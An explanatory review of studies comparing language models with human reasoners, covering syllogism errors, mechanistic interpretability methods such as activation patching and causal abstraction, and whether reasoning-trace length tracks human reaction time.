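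### Mistakes that people and models share

In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) compared people's answers with those of PaLM 2, a family of Google models in four sizes. The human answers came from an online experiment in which 139 people chose among eight conclusions and "nothing follows". The models got 30 versions of each problem, about unrelated groups such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, and were told to think step by step.

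On the 27 syllogisms with a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best PaLM 2 model about 75% of the time. PaLM 2 is several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence about current models. From "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", most people wrongly conclude that no artists are chemists. Only 3% of people's answers give the valid conclusion, that some chemists are not artists. PaLM 2 also did very badly on this syllogism at every size. Like people, the models preferred conclusions whose terms came in the same order as in the premises, although the order makes no logical difference.

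The models also differ from people. People are reluctant to answer "nothing follows", but PaLM 2 gave this answer even less often. It almost never did so, including on the 37 problems where the answer is correct. Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, had about the same average accuracy as people but failed on some syllogisms that people find easy.

### What the comparison with mReasoner licenses

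Eisape and colleagues interpreted the mistakes using mReasoner, the program based on Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models. Given "some artists are bakers" and "some bakers are chemists", mReasoner might build a model with three people: one who is an artist, a baker and a chemist, one who is an artist and a baker, and one who is only an artist. If the program stops here, it wrongly answers that some artists are chemists, because that is true in this model. It may instead look for a counterexample. It can split the first person into two people so that both premises stay true but the conclusion is false, and it then answers that nothing follows.

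Four settings determine how many individuals mReasoner includes, how varied these are, how often it looks for counterexamples, and whether it reacts to one by weakening its conclusion or by answering "nothing follows". Eisape and colleagues ran the program with 1,296 combinations of settings, rather than tuning the settings to match each language model. They looked for the main ways in which the answers varied across the 923 combinations that finished in time. A single dimension accounted for 77% of the variation, and it mostly reflected how often the program looked for counterexamples. They then placed each language model's answers on this dimension. Larger models were closer to the end that the researchers call deliberative.

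Looking for counterexamples also makes mReasoner more accurate, so the larger models might have scored higher on deliberation only because they were right more often. But they still scored higher when Eisape and colleagues compared only the models' mistakes.

This supports the claim that larger PaLM 2 models make mistakes more like those of an mReasoner that often looks for counterexamples, but it does not show that the models look for counterexamples themselves. Any set of answers has a position on the dimension, even one from a system that builds no mental models. Eisape and colleagues draw their conclusion only on the assumption that language models use the same heuristics as people, and they acknowledge that the models might apply rules, estimate probabilities or do something that no theory of human reasoning describes.

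The analysis also left out the 37 problems that have no valid conclusion, where a search for counterexamples should matter most. A system that searched well would find a counterexample to every conclusion it tried, and so would have good reason to answer "nothing follows". PaLM 2 failed to give that answer, which is evidence against taking the label "deliberative" literally. The evidence isn't decisive, because the models did give that answer when they were questioned in a different way.

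### The ascription fallacy

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, warn against the ascription fallacy, which is inferring that a system works as people do because it answers as they do. In LAPITHS, their framework for judging such claims, matching performance is one consideration alongside how general a system is and how closely its structure corresponds to the natural system it models.

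Da Pelo and colleagues mainly criticise Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on over ten million decisions from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers proposed it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues object that Centaur was trained to agree with people, so we would expect agreement whatever the mechanism. The agreement is therefore evidence only of weak equivalence.

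A further experiment used the two-step task, a standard test of how people learn from rewards. Other language models, which had no special training on the task but could look up a description of its structure, fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. In some cases the difference was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that fitting people's choices this well doesn't depend on Centaur's training. It is weaker evidence that Centaur works differently from people, because the other systems were also language models and might share its mechanism.

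The argument also applies to PaLM 2, though its human-like fallacies were less predictable than Centaur's successes because it had no further training on people's answers in experiments. It could still have learned these fallacies from fallacious arguments in its training text, without having anything that corresponds to an incomplete mental model.

### Patching and ablation

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, went beyond answers and changed the models' internal states on problems such as:

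- Clean prompt: A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is
- Corrupted prompt: A is True, B is True, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is

The correct answer is "True" for the clean prompt and "False" for the corrupted one. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves its internal state at one token and layer of the clean run. The researcher then copies this state into the same place in the corrupted run and lets the later layers run on it. If the model's answer shifts towards "True", the copied state contained information that distinguishes the prompts.

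A researcher can follow the information through the network by repeating this at every token and layer. Patching the value of B works well in an early layer, because later layers then process B as false. It works less well in deeper layers, because the representations of other tokens already contain the old value, so the researcher has to patch those tokens instead.

Mean ablation needs only the clean prompt. The researcher replaces a layer's output at certain tokens with an average and measures how much the model's confidence in the correct answer falls. To test the facts in the example, Chen and colleagues replaced a layer's output at every token of "A is True, B is False" with its average over the whole prompt. A large fall means the answer depended on something specific in that layer's output at those tokens. Patching, by contrast, shows where there is enough information to restore an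 answer.

### Facts, then expression, then query

Chen and colleagues wrote 20,000 pairs of prompts based on eleven laws of propositional logic, including double negation, De Morgan's laws and distributivity. About half the problems needed one step. The others defined an intermediate letter, such as M = (A and B), and then asked about a combination of M and another letter. Each problem came in two orders, with either the facts or the expression first. The models had to answer without writing any working.

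| Model | Facts first: correct on clean prompt | Facts first: correct on both prompts | Expression first: correct on clean prompt | Expression first: correct on both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0% | 75.4% | 74.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 76.6% | 74.4% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 38.4% | 60.3% | 37.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.1% | 35.1% | 66.7% | 40.0% |

The analysis of the models' internal states covers only pairs that a model answered correctly in both versions, so it does not show how the models fail. Some of the pairs for Llama and Mistral may also be lucky guesses rather than successful reasoning, since a model that guessed independently on each prompt would get both right a quarter of the time.

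Mean ablation showed the same order in all four models. Removing what a layer computed about the facts did the most damage in the early layers. For the expression, removal did the most damage in the middle layers, and for the query, in the late layers. The stages overlap, and Chen and colleagues emphasize their relative order more than exact boundaries. In two-step problems, the later stages spread over more layers but stayed in the same order.

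Patching gave similar results. When the facts came first, most of the effect was at the truth-value tokens in the early layers, the last token of the expression in the middle layers, and the last token of the query in the late layers.

The prompts with the expression first tested whether this order arises only because the models process the prompt from beginning to end. The order of the stages stayed the same, although in Qwen3 they fell closer together. This is the most informative result, because the route through the tokens can't be the same for both prompt orders. A token in these models can draw only on earlier tokens, so when the expression comes first, its tokens have no access to the facts, and the model has to combine the two at some later token. For the same reason, patching the expression in these prompts can't have any effect, so the evidence for its role there comes from ablation.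 The late role of the query is less surprising, since the model has to answer right after it.

### What the attention heads do

Chen and colleagues also sorted attention heads into three types. Splitting heads attend to the commas between parts of the prompt, transmission heads gather information within a part, and fact-retrieval heads attend back to the truth values. They then replaced the outputs of the most important heads of each type with averages. In Qwen3-14B with the facts first, replacing the outputs of 64 fact-retrieval heads reduced the model's margin for the correct answer (the probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one) by an average of 0.74, compared with 0.72 for transmission heads and 0.39 for splitting heads. Replacing the outputs of 64 heads outside the three groups made almost no difference.

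The ablations support a real division of labour among the heads only in Qwen3. In Llama, accuracy fell to about the same level whichever type Chen and colleagues removed. Mistral did badly even when they removed heads from outside the groups. They found all three types in every model, but their method gave each important head whichever of the three labels fitted it best, so it was bound to fill most of the categories.

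The truth values kept affecting the answer in late layers, after most of the information had moved to the query. This effect was larger for the kinds of problem that a model more often got wrong (an average correlation of 0.45). Chen and colleagues suggest that a model uses the facts again when it can't condense them in one pass.

### Laws of logic and truth values

The facts give a value for every letter, so a model can solve each problem by working out one row of a truth table, without applying any of the eleven laws. For example, it can evaluate "not A or not B" without De Morgan's law, which says that this expression is equivalent to "not (A and B)". Qwen3-14B got all the De Morgan problems right in both orders, but this is not evidence that it uses the law.

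"A and not A" is false whatever A is, so a model that used this law as a rule could ignore the value of A. Qwen3-14B correctly answered only 54% of the problems based on this law when the facts came first, and 48% when the expression came first. On problems based on "A or not A", which is always true, its accuracy fell from 86% with the facts first to 51% with the expression first. Classical logic therefore doesn't describe the model's answers exactly, and the model doesn't seem to apply these two laws reliably.

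A model could still compute "and", "or" and "not" by some general method. The feed-forward networks between the attention layers would be a natural place to do this. Chen and colleagues measured when these networks matter but not what they compute, so their results don't show whether the networks carry out Boolean operations.

### Circuits for implications and syllogisms

Chen and colleagues summarise two earlier studies, both from 2024, that looked for the particular attention heads a model needs. Hong and colleagues studied how Mistral-7B and two Gemma 2 models solve one-step problems with implications. They identified four families of heads: locating, mover, processing and decision heads. Together, these heads find the relevant rule, move information to where the model needs it, and select the answer. Kim, Valentino and Freitas divided syllogistic inference into a part that retrieves premises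 and a part that assembles a conclusion.

Both circuits retrieve the relevant material before they produce an answer. Both studies make more specific claims than Chen and colleagues, who describe how the whole network organises its work. The specific heads may be less stable than the algorithm they carry out. Chen and colleagues cite Tigges and colleagues, who found that the heads responsible for a function can change as a model trains or grows while the overall algorithm stays the same.

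When a syllogism is about familiar things rather than letters, a model may combine the premises with what it learned in training. People accept a conclusion more readily if they already believe it, whether or not it follows, and Dasgupta and colleagues found the same tendency in language models in 2022. Eisape and colleagues avoided this effect in their comparison by using syllogisms about unrelated groups of people. Suppose the premises are "all dogs are animals" and "some animals are cats", from which nothing follows about dogs and cats. A model that avoids the error of concluding that some dogs are cats may do so because the conclusion doesn't follow, or only because it learned in training that no dogs are cats. A circuit found with letters can explain only the first possibility.

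### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction gives an exact form to the claim that a network's internal steps match those of a procedure. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule that computes each variable from others. Let L be the network and H the algorithm, and let Run(L) be the values that all of L's variables take when it runs. We then need two maps. The map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an abstraction of L if

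τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers, where Lᵢ is the network after the intervention. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. Unlike Buller's definition of strong equivalence, this one also covers states that an experimenter forces on the two systems.

A small network in the paper gives an example of τ. One neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. If the inputs are equal, both neurons output zero, and otherwise exactly one is positive. The pair therefore corresponds to a single variable in the algorithm, "x₁ equals x₂", and τ computes its value by checking whether the two neurons' outputs are equal.

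The usual test is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, the base, but replaces one internal state with its value from another prompt, the source. In a two-step problem, for example, M might be "A and B" and the question whether "M and G" is true. In the base, A and G are true and B is false, so M is false and the answer is "false". The table shows what the answer to the base should become if the swapped state contains M, only B, or the finished answer.

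| Source | Source's own answer | Swapped state contains M | Swapped state contains only B | Swapped state contains the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, B true, G false | False | True | True | False |
| A false, B true, G false | False | False | True | False |

Only a state that contains M gives "true" for the first source and "false" for the second. In the first row, the model gives an answer that is wrong for both the base and the source, so it cannot have copied either answer. The first test alone would not show that the state contains M, because a state that contains only B also passes it. Researchers therefore use many pairs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

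### When every algorithm fits

Large models seldom represent a variable in its own set of neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a function that expresses a layer's numbers in new coordinates without losing information. They then swap some of those coordinates. In distributed alignment search, they train the map to make as many swaps as possible succeed.

A powerful enough map between a system's internal states and an algorithm's variables can create the match it is supposed to find, as an example that Geiger and colleagues use for a different purpose shows. An algorithm takes four inputs, checks whether the first two are equal (B₁) and whether the last two are equal (B₂), and outputs whether B₁ and B₂ agree. A second system stores B₁ in D₁, but computes the final answer directly from the four inputs, stores it in D₂ and copies D₂ to the output. Nothing reads D₁, but if we define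 B₂ as "D₁ and D₂ are equal", the second system translates exactly into the algorithm. Setting B₂ to true then means making D₂ equal to D₁, so the intervention itself makes the output depend on D₁.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result of this kind. If there are no limits on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that:

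- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- no two inputs leave a layer in the same state;
- each layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

Different inputs produce different network states, so the map can in effect identify the input from the state. It can then compute what the algorithm would do after a swap and select a state that makes the network do the same. With such maps, two systems that give the same answers always pass the test, so the interventions add no evidence beyond the answers, and the test can't distinguish strong equivalence from weak equivalence.

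The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but in practice the problem also arises when the network can't. In one task, Sutter and colleagues had the Pythia models, a set of language models of different sizes, complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a complex map, they could match the algorithm to the two smallest models, which can't do the task. The match was perfect for untrained models with random weights.

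### Restricting the map

The most common reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations of the coordinates or other linear functions, so that the theorem no longer applies. In the same experiments, the success of linear maps rose and fell roughly with the model's own ability during training, while the most complex maps succeeded almost perfectly throughout. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring them. There is also growing evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which a linear map would miss.

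Another reply is to require that a map work on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach questions about implementation and representation. Sutter and colleagues provide some support for this. A map they trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with another set. Yet their maps did generalise to more ordinary new examples, so the requirement helps only if the new inputs differ from the old ones in a way that matters.

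In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that linear maps can mislead too. For example, a model might correctly write "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Adding a neuron that registers whether the subject is male or female doesn't change the model's behaviour if nothing reads that neuron, but a linear map can combine it with the direction that controls the verb.

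Suppose the gender neuron is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman", and the number direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, so the two subjects have the states (−2, −1) and (2, −1). A researcher takes the 45-degree line between the two directions and gives "the man" the coordinate of "the woman" along it. This moves "the man" by (2, 2), to (0, 1). The number is now plural, and the model writes "The man next to the counter are". It looks as though gender controls the verb, although swapping the gender neuron alone would not have changed it.

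Real models can also have directions that distinguish inputs but play no part in a given task. *Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search found such false features in pretrained models for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Success under intervention is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a network to match an algorithm, even with a linear map. Researchers also need evidence that the model connects the two directions when nobody intervenes.

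### A rule, a procedure or an order

Chen and colleagues trained no alignment map, so these objections don't affect their results. However, they copied the whole state at a token, or removed everything a layer computed about part of the prompt, so they did not isolate a variable. In the middle layers, the state at the last token of the expression might contain the value of "not A or not B", or only the values of A and B, collected there for later layers to use. Patching would restore the correct answer in either case.

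Their results therefore establish an order of processing but not a proof procedure. Two-step problems would allow a stronger test. If a model computes M first, it should have a state that passes both tests in the table above and appears in an earlier layer than the answer. The stages spread over more layers in two-step problems, which is consistent with computing M first, but also with combining all the facts at once and taking longer to do so.

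The circuit that Hong and colleagues describe is closer to a step in a proof, because it finds a rule and uses it to select an answer. But forward and backward chaining hardly differ when there is only one step. Small transformers trained on implication chains and trees provide better evidence of a procedure, because their problems were long enough to show in which direction the network worked.

Evidence that a model has a rule of logic would have to meet something like Evans's criterion, that a single state helps explain all the judgements that depend on the rule. If a model has a rule for "and", altering the corresponding part of the network should change its answers to every kind of expression that contains "and", but not to those that contain only "or". Chen and colleagues did not test this. The heads they removed find and move information, which a model needs to do whatever logic it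 follows.

### Neurons as reasons

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb use logic to assign a proposition to each neuron, rather than to ask whether a network follows an algorithm. They choose a set of possible inputs, which they call worlds, and record the neuron's activation in each one. This list of activations is the neuron's reasons vector. On the logical reading, the neuron represents the proposition that is true in exactly those worlds where its activation is positive.

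The vector also shows how strongly the neuron supports any other proposition. Multiplying each world's probability by e raised to the neuron's activation there, then rescaling the results to add up to one, changes the proposition's odds by some factor. The neuron's strength as a reason for the proposition is half the logarithm of that factor. If there are four equally likely worlds and the proposition is true in the first two, a neuron with activations 1, 1, −1 and −1 multiplies the odds by e², so its strength is 1. A neuron with activations 1, 1, 1 and −1 represents a different proposition, which is true in the first three worlds, but it still supports the original proposition with a strength of about 0.28. One neuron can thus be a reason for several propositions, and the vectors of a group of neurons can be added together.

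Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method by intervening on a small Qwen2.5 model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They used the method to choose ten neurons in the last layer, and changing those neurons' activations reversed about 98% of the model's correct answers in each direction. This shows that the method finds neurons that affect the answer. It is weaker evidence of how the model reaches that answer, because the last layer comes directly before the output and some of the changes pushed activations to several times their usual size in the opposite direction.

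They tested the method on images, income data and film reviews, but not on logical inference. The method assigns propositions but doesn't show how a network gets from one to the next, so it gives neither a proof procedure nor an order of steps. The propositions also depend on the choice of worlds, because two propositions that are true in the same sampled worlds look identical even if they differ in other worlds. In the two-step problem above, the method could pick out neurons that are positive exactly when M is true. An interchange intervention would then be needed to test whether the model uses those neurons to represent M.

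## Reasoning length compared with human reaction time

The length of a language model's reasoning trace varies from problem to problem and is the model's closest counterpart to human reaction time. In 2025, researchers found that models tend to write longer traces for problems that take people longer. A dispute followed over what, if anything, this shows about how the models reason.

### The cost-of-thinking study

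Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and three colleagues published *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* in PNAS in November 2025. A large reasoning model is a language model trained to write a reasoning trace before its answer. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, training rewards the model for correct answers and penalises it for wrong ones, leaving it to find its own way to the solution.

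De Varda and colleagues gave people and models the same problems, timed the people to the millisecond and counted the tokens in the models' reasoning traces. The seven tasks were arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judging whether statements are consistent, reasoning about relations, intuitive judgements about short stories, and ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and ARC puzzles took the most of both.

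*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports the two main correlations between DeepSeek-R1's trace length and human reaction time. The correlation within a task averaged 0.57 over the seven tasks. The correlation across tasks, computed from each task's average time and average length, was 0.97.

The second figure is more striking, but it supports a different claim. Suppose a model wrote about 100 tokens for every arithmetic problem, 1,000 for every syllogism and 10,000 for every ARC puzzle, however hard the particular problem was. Its correlation across tasks could be almost perfect while its correlation within each task was zero. Another model might write more on the problems within each task that take people longer, but write the most on arithmetic, which people do fastest. Its correlations would be high within tasks but poor across them.

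The correlation across tasks therefore shows that the kinds of problem that are demanding for people also tend to be demanding for the model. It rests on only seven points, and the tasks differ in many ways besides difficulty. For example, an ARC puzzle requires filling in a whole grid, while an arithmetic problem needs only a number. The correlations within tasks show that the pattern also holds among problems of the same kind. These correlations are harder to explain by task format, but a correlation of 0.57 leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained.

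### What a token count measures

De Varda counted tokens because a model's processing time depends more on the computer than on how much work the model does on a problem. A faster machine would produce the same trace, with the same number of tokens, in less time. However, token counts do not measure time, and they also depend on how each model splits text into tokens.

Sternberg could treat his slope of 38 milliseconds per digit as the duration of one comparison, but the number of tokens in a trace can't be converted into durations this way, because the same reasoning step can take three tokens or thirty, depending on the wording. For example, "A gives B" and "since A is true, and the first rule says that A implies B, we can conclude that B is true" report the same application of a rule. Researchers can therefore compare tokens with seconds only in relative terms, such as whether both rise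 from one problem to the next.

A token count also doesn't show how much of the processing within the layers contributes to the answer. A longer trace means more processing, because the model runs all its layers for every token, but that processing may not be spread evenly over the task. The small transformer that found paths through trees, for example, did most of its search before it wrote the first node.

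Some researchers have looked for a closer counterpart to human processing time in a model's layers. *Linking forward-pass dynamics in Transformers and real-time human processing* (2025) proposes using Transformers as explicit models of human processing, as well as to predict people's responses. The Decoder's *Transformer models show surprising parallels to human thinking study finds* reports that people tend to be slower or make more errors on items where a model needs more layers to settle on an answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Time-for-Accuracy*, distinguish the length of a trace from the sequential computation it makes possible, which they estimate from how necessary its steps are. Both approaches could reveal differences between two traces of equal length.

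### From a correlation to a mechanism

Three critical letters in PNAS followed in 2026, and de Varda and colleagues answered each one. Hu and Wang summarize the exchange, but Hu wrote one of the letters.

Marin Dujmović argued that two systems can have similar patterns of behaviour without sharing a mechanism, and compared a bird with a car. The point is presumably that both take longer to reach more distant places, so their travel times would correlate even though one flaps its wings and the other burns fuel.

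Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin had examined the form of such inferences in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), where they express researchers' arguments about models and brains in first-order logic. Applied to trace lengths, the argument that they warn against would be:

- If the model reasons as people do, its trace lengths will correlate with their reaction times.
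- Its trace lengths correlate with their reaction times.
- Therefore, the model reasons as people do.

This is affirming the consequent, the same fallacy as concluding that a student has an essay to write because she is studying late. Scientists usually offer a correlation as evidence rather than deductive proof, and evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it was more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternatives. By that standard too, the correlation is weak evidence about mechanism, because almost any method that does more work on harder problems would produce a positive correlation. Forward chaining and backward chaining, for example, both take more steps on a longer chain of rules, so the step counts of each would correlate with the other's and with the reaction times of anyone who finds long chains hard.

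De Varda and colleagues replied that the similarity between models' reasoning length and human reaction time is an empirical finding worth explaining, and that their claim is about the rational level, not the algorithmic one. The rational level concerns how a system should divide its effort, given its goals and limits. If people and models both do better by working longer on harder problems, both may come to work that way, whatever procedures they use. In Marr's terms, this moves the claim from the middle level to the top one.

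Whether the reply is a retreat depends on how one reads the original claim. According to the abstract of an early version, which covered only four tasks, reasoning models mirror "core features of problem and task complexity in human cognition", which is compatible with the reply. MIT News reported the stronger conclusion that, in at least one important way, the models have a human-like approach to thinking. The correlations don't support this conclusion if "approach" means a procedure.

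A correlation is not enough to establish even the weaker claim. Dividing effort rationally means weighing the benefit of further work against the burden it adds. For people, extra thinking takes time and causes fatigue, but MIT News's description of the model's training mentions no penalty for extra tokens. If there was no penalty, rewarding correct answers encouraged longer reasoning on hard problems but did not obviously encourage shorter reasoning on easy ones.

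### Traces as scaffolding or habit

In another letter, Yueqing Hu argued that a trace may serve as "performative scaffolding", meaning that its tokens affect what the model writes next but need not describe the computation that produces the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace's length can reflect how much thinking a problem requires even if the trace is unfaithful, just as a person's spoken account of their reasoning can be inaccurate.

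This reply seems correct but incomplete. A model could write meaningless filler and still write more of it on hard problems, and its trace lengths would then correlate with human reaction times. De Varda told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is correct, and that the real computation probably takes place in a non-linguistic form. But if the trace doesn't describe the computation, its length is only an indirect measure of how much computation the model did, and researchers need other evidence that the two are correlated.

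Ivan Vankov and colleagues changed the reasoning-effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and found that accuracy hardly changed in five of six tasks. The model also wrote lengthy traces for problems as trivial as 2 + 2. They concluded that trace length may reflect a learned habit of wordiness rather than extra effort on problems that need it.

De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and that their length follows several known sources of difficulty in arithmetic. Every trace may have some minimum length, with the model writing more for harder problems. This would explain why easy problems such as 2 + 2 get unnecessary text, and trace length could still correlate with difficulty.

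An earlier study by Hu and other colleagues also suggests that a habit of wordiness isn't the whole explanation. They examined smaller models that had learned to reason by imitating the traces of larger ones. The smaller models still wrote long traces, but the lengths had an average correlation of 0.34 with human reaction times, compared with 0.64 for the larger models. So a model can learn to write long reasoning traces without matching their length to the problem nearly as well.

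### Changing the reasoning effort

Hu and Wang tested whether the correlation between trace length and reaction time depends on the effort setting. They ran GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high effort on the same tasks as de Varda and colleagues, except the ARC puzzles. The correlation was positive for both models in all six tasks at every setting, ranging from 0.24 to 0.91.

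| Measure | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation across tasks | 0.893 | 0.887 | 0.892 |
| Average correlation within tasks, on a transformed scale | 0.570 | 0.567 | 0.562 |
| Arithmetic contrasts in the human direction | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

The averages within tasks are almost identical, but the statistical test was inconclusive. The data were between 2.3 and 2.4 times as probable if effort made no difference as if it did. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, usually has to reach three to count as even moderate evidence. Each comparison used only twelve pairs of correlations.

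A more serious problem is that the effort setting barely changed the traces. In arithmetic, their average length was almost the same at all three levels. Hu and Wang say in their methods that if effort doesn't change trace length, the manipulation has failed and a stable correlation is uninformative. They then interpret the failure as a finding. In their view, the setting limits how much the model may write, but training has already determined how it divides its tokens among problems. That may be so, but because trace length hardly changed, the stable correlations are not evidence that the similarity to people survives a change of effort.

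An effort setting could change how long a model reasons without changing the correlation. Hu and Wang correlated the logarithms of reasoning length and human reaction time. If high effort made every trace exactly three times as long, it would add log 3 to the logarithm of every length, and the correlation would stay the same. The test can therefore detect a change in how a model divides its effort among problems, but not a change in the total alone.

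The arithmetic contrasts are better evidence. Hu and Wang compared subtraction with addition, problems that need a carry with those that don't, three numbers with two, and two-digit numbers with one-digit ones. People took longer on the harder version in every case, and the models wrote more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. However, effort hardly affected the arithmetic traces, so the 48 comparisons are closer to 16 comparisons made three times than to 48 independent ones. Some of the results could also come from the models restating the problem, since three numbers take more tokens to restate than two.

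The carry contrast is harder to explain that way, because 27 + 15 and 21 + 15 are the same length. A carry significantly slowed people on problems in digits but not on problems in words. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote significantly more on carry problems in digits at all three settings, though the evidence for the two models combined was weaker. So the length of the larger model's traces depends on at least one feature of the calculation itself. This would happen if the model had learned from worked examples to write out the carrying step, whether or not its layers add numbers in columns.

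### Success and failure on the same problem

A correlation across problems combines how a system responds to difficulty with how long it persists once a problem proves difficult. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) separated the two by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. Wang used the public data from de Varda and colleagues, which include six reasoning models, and the human studies behind them.

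On the ARC puzzles, models again tended to write more where people took longer, though the correlations were small, between 0.16 and 0.30. But people and models failed in opposite ways. The table converts Wang's separate estimates for people and models into percentages.

| Task | People: successful attempts compared with failed ones | Models: successful attempts compared with failed ones |
|---|---|---|
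| ARC puzzles | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Intuitive judgements | 11% longer | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

The ARC result is the strongest. For intuitive judgements, the human difference could be due to chance, although the difference between people and models is significant. In relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both people and models. A joint analysis of the problems they shared still found a difference between the two groups, but this result is fragile because each model made only five to eight errors.

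Some people seem to have given up early on the ARC puzzles, which may explain why people's failures were shorter. Others worked for a long time and still failed. In the quickest quarter of failed attempts, the typical person made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models' failed traces contained more expressions of hesitation, such as "wait" and "actually", than successful traces of the same length. In relational reasoning, the failed traces contained more repetition.

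Gaps in the data limit the comparison. They lack participant identifiers, so the human pattern may arise partly because careful people are both slower and more accurate. Each model attempted each problem only once, so Wang compares a model that solved a puzzle with other models that didn't, and can't say whether a single model's longer attempts at the same puzzle are the ones that fail.

Wang explains the results with the value of computation, which makes the idea of rational effort more precise. Let V(s) be the expected value of stopping in state s and giving the best answer so far, and let κ be the cost of one more unit of work. Continuing is worthwhile if

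E[V(s′) − V(s)] − κ > 0,

where s′ is the state after that unit and E stands for the expected value. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 points and another minute would raise the chance of finding it from 60% to 65%. The minute is worth 0.5 points, so a person should continue if it costs 0.3 and stop if it costs 0.8.

Two systems could therefore use the same search procedure but differ in how long they search before failing. A system that searches until it accepts an answer or reaches its length limit will tend to have long failures, while one that gives up when progress seems to take too much effort will have many short ones. Wang's results are evidence that people and models differ in when they stop. Neither those results nor the original correlation shows whether they search in the same way.

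People and models may both divide their effort rationally, but if effort has different drawbacks for each, they may not divide it in the same way. Wang proposes randomly assigning different token limits to repeated attempts at the same problem. If accuracy rises with the limit, long failures may result from a policy that works well on average. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing, the extra writing contributes little.

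### Educated guesses and invented words

A reasoning model might write more on a harder syllogism because it has learned which forms of syllogism are hard. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to avoid this by using problems whose form gives no such clue. Abductive reasoning looks for the best explanation of some facts. In one of his problems, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The solver has to decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. (The phone is the better explanation.)

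Arthur timed 120 people on 160 problems of this kind, each person answering 40. Longer problems took people longer, with a correlation of 0.67, much of which presumably reflects reading time, so he removed the effect of problem length before comparing people with models. The remaining correlations between human reaction time and reasoning length ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. A single trace is a noisy measure, much like a single person's reaction time. Averaging the lengths of many traces for each problem, sampled with some randomness, raised the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B from 0.41 to 0.55.

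The models also tended to make mistakes on the same problems as people. People were correct 82.5% of the time on problems that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. This overlap makes it less likely that the models had memorized the answers, although the problems came from a public collection.

Arthur also tested DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, by asking it to think step by step. The length of its output also correlated with reaction times. The correlation of 0.20 was the weakest, but it didn't differ significantly from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33. The study therefore extends the similarity to a new kind of problem, but doesn't show that the similarity depends on the training that turns a language model into a reasoning model.

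Arthur's results also bear on Vankov and colleagues' objection. When Arthur raised the effort setting of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 69.2% on the third of problems that people found hardest, but didn't improve significantly on the easiest third. Extra effort may therefore seem useless in an experiment where the model already solves most problems at the lowest setting.

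The similarity between reasoning length and human reaction time does not extend to every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) used two Italian experiments with invented words. In one, people chose which of two invented words, such as "enfi" and "mavinchi", seemed closer in meaning to a real word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism). In the other, they matched an invented word to one of two real words. Each experiment had 60 participants and 50 items.

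Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, did both experiments with two versions of the instructions, which gives eight correlations between trace length and reaction time. Only one was statistically reliable, at 0.28. If there were no relationship and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result in eight would be about a third. The eight correlations average about 0.1. With 50 items, a test would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more than 40% of the time, so a weak relationship remains possible, but Chen and colleagues found no general correspondence.

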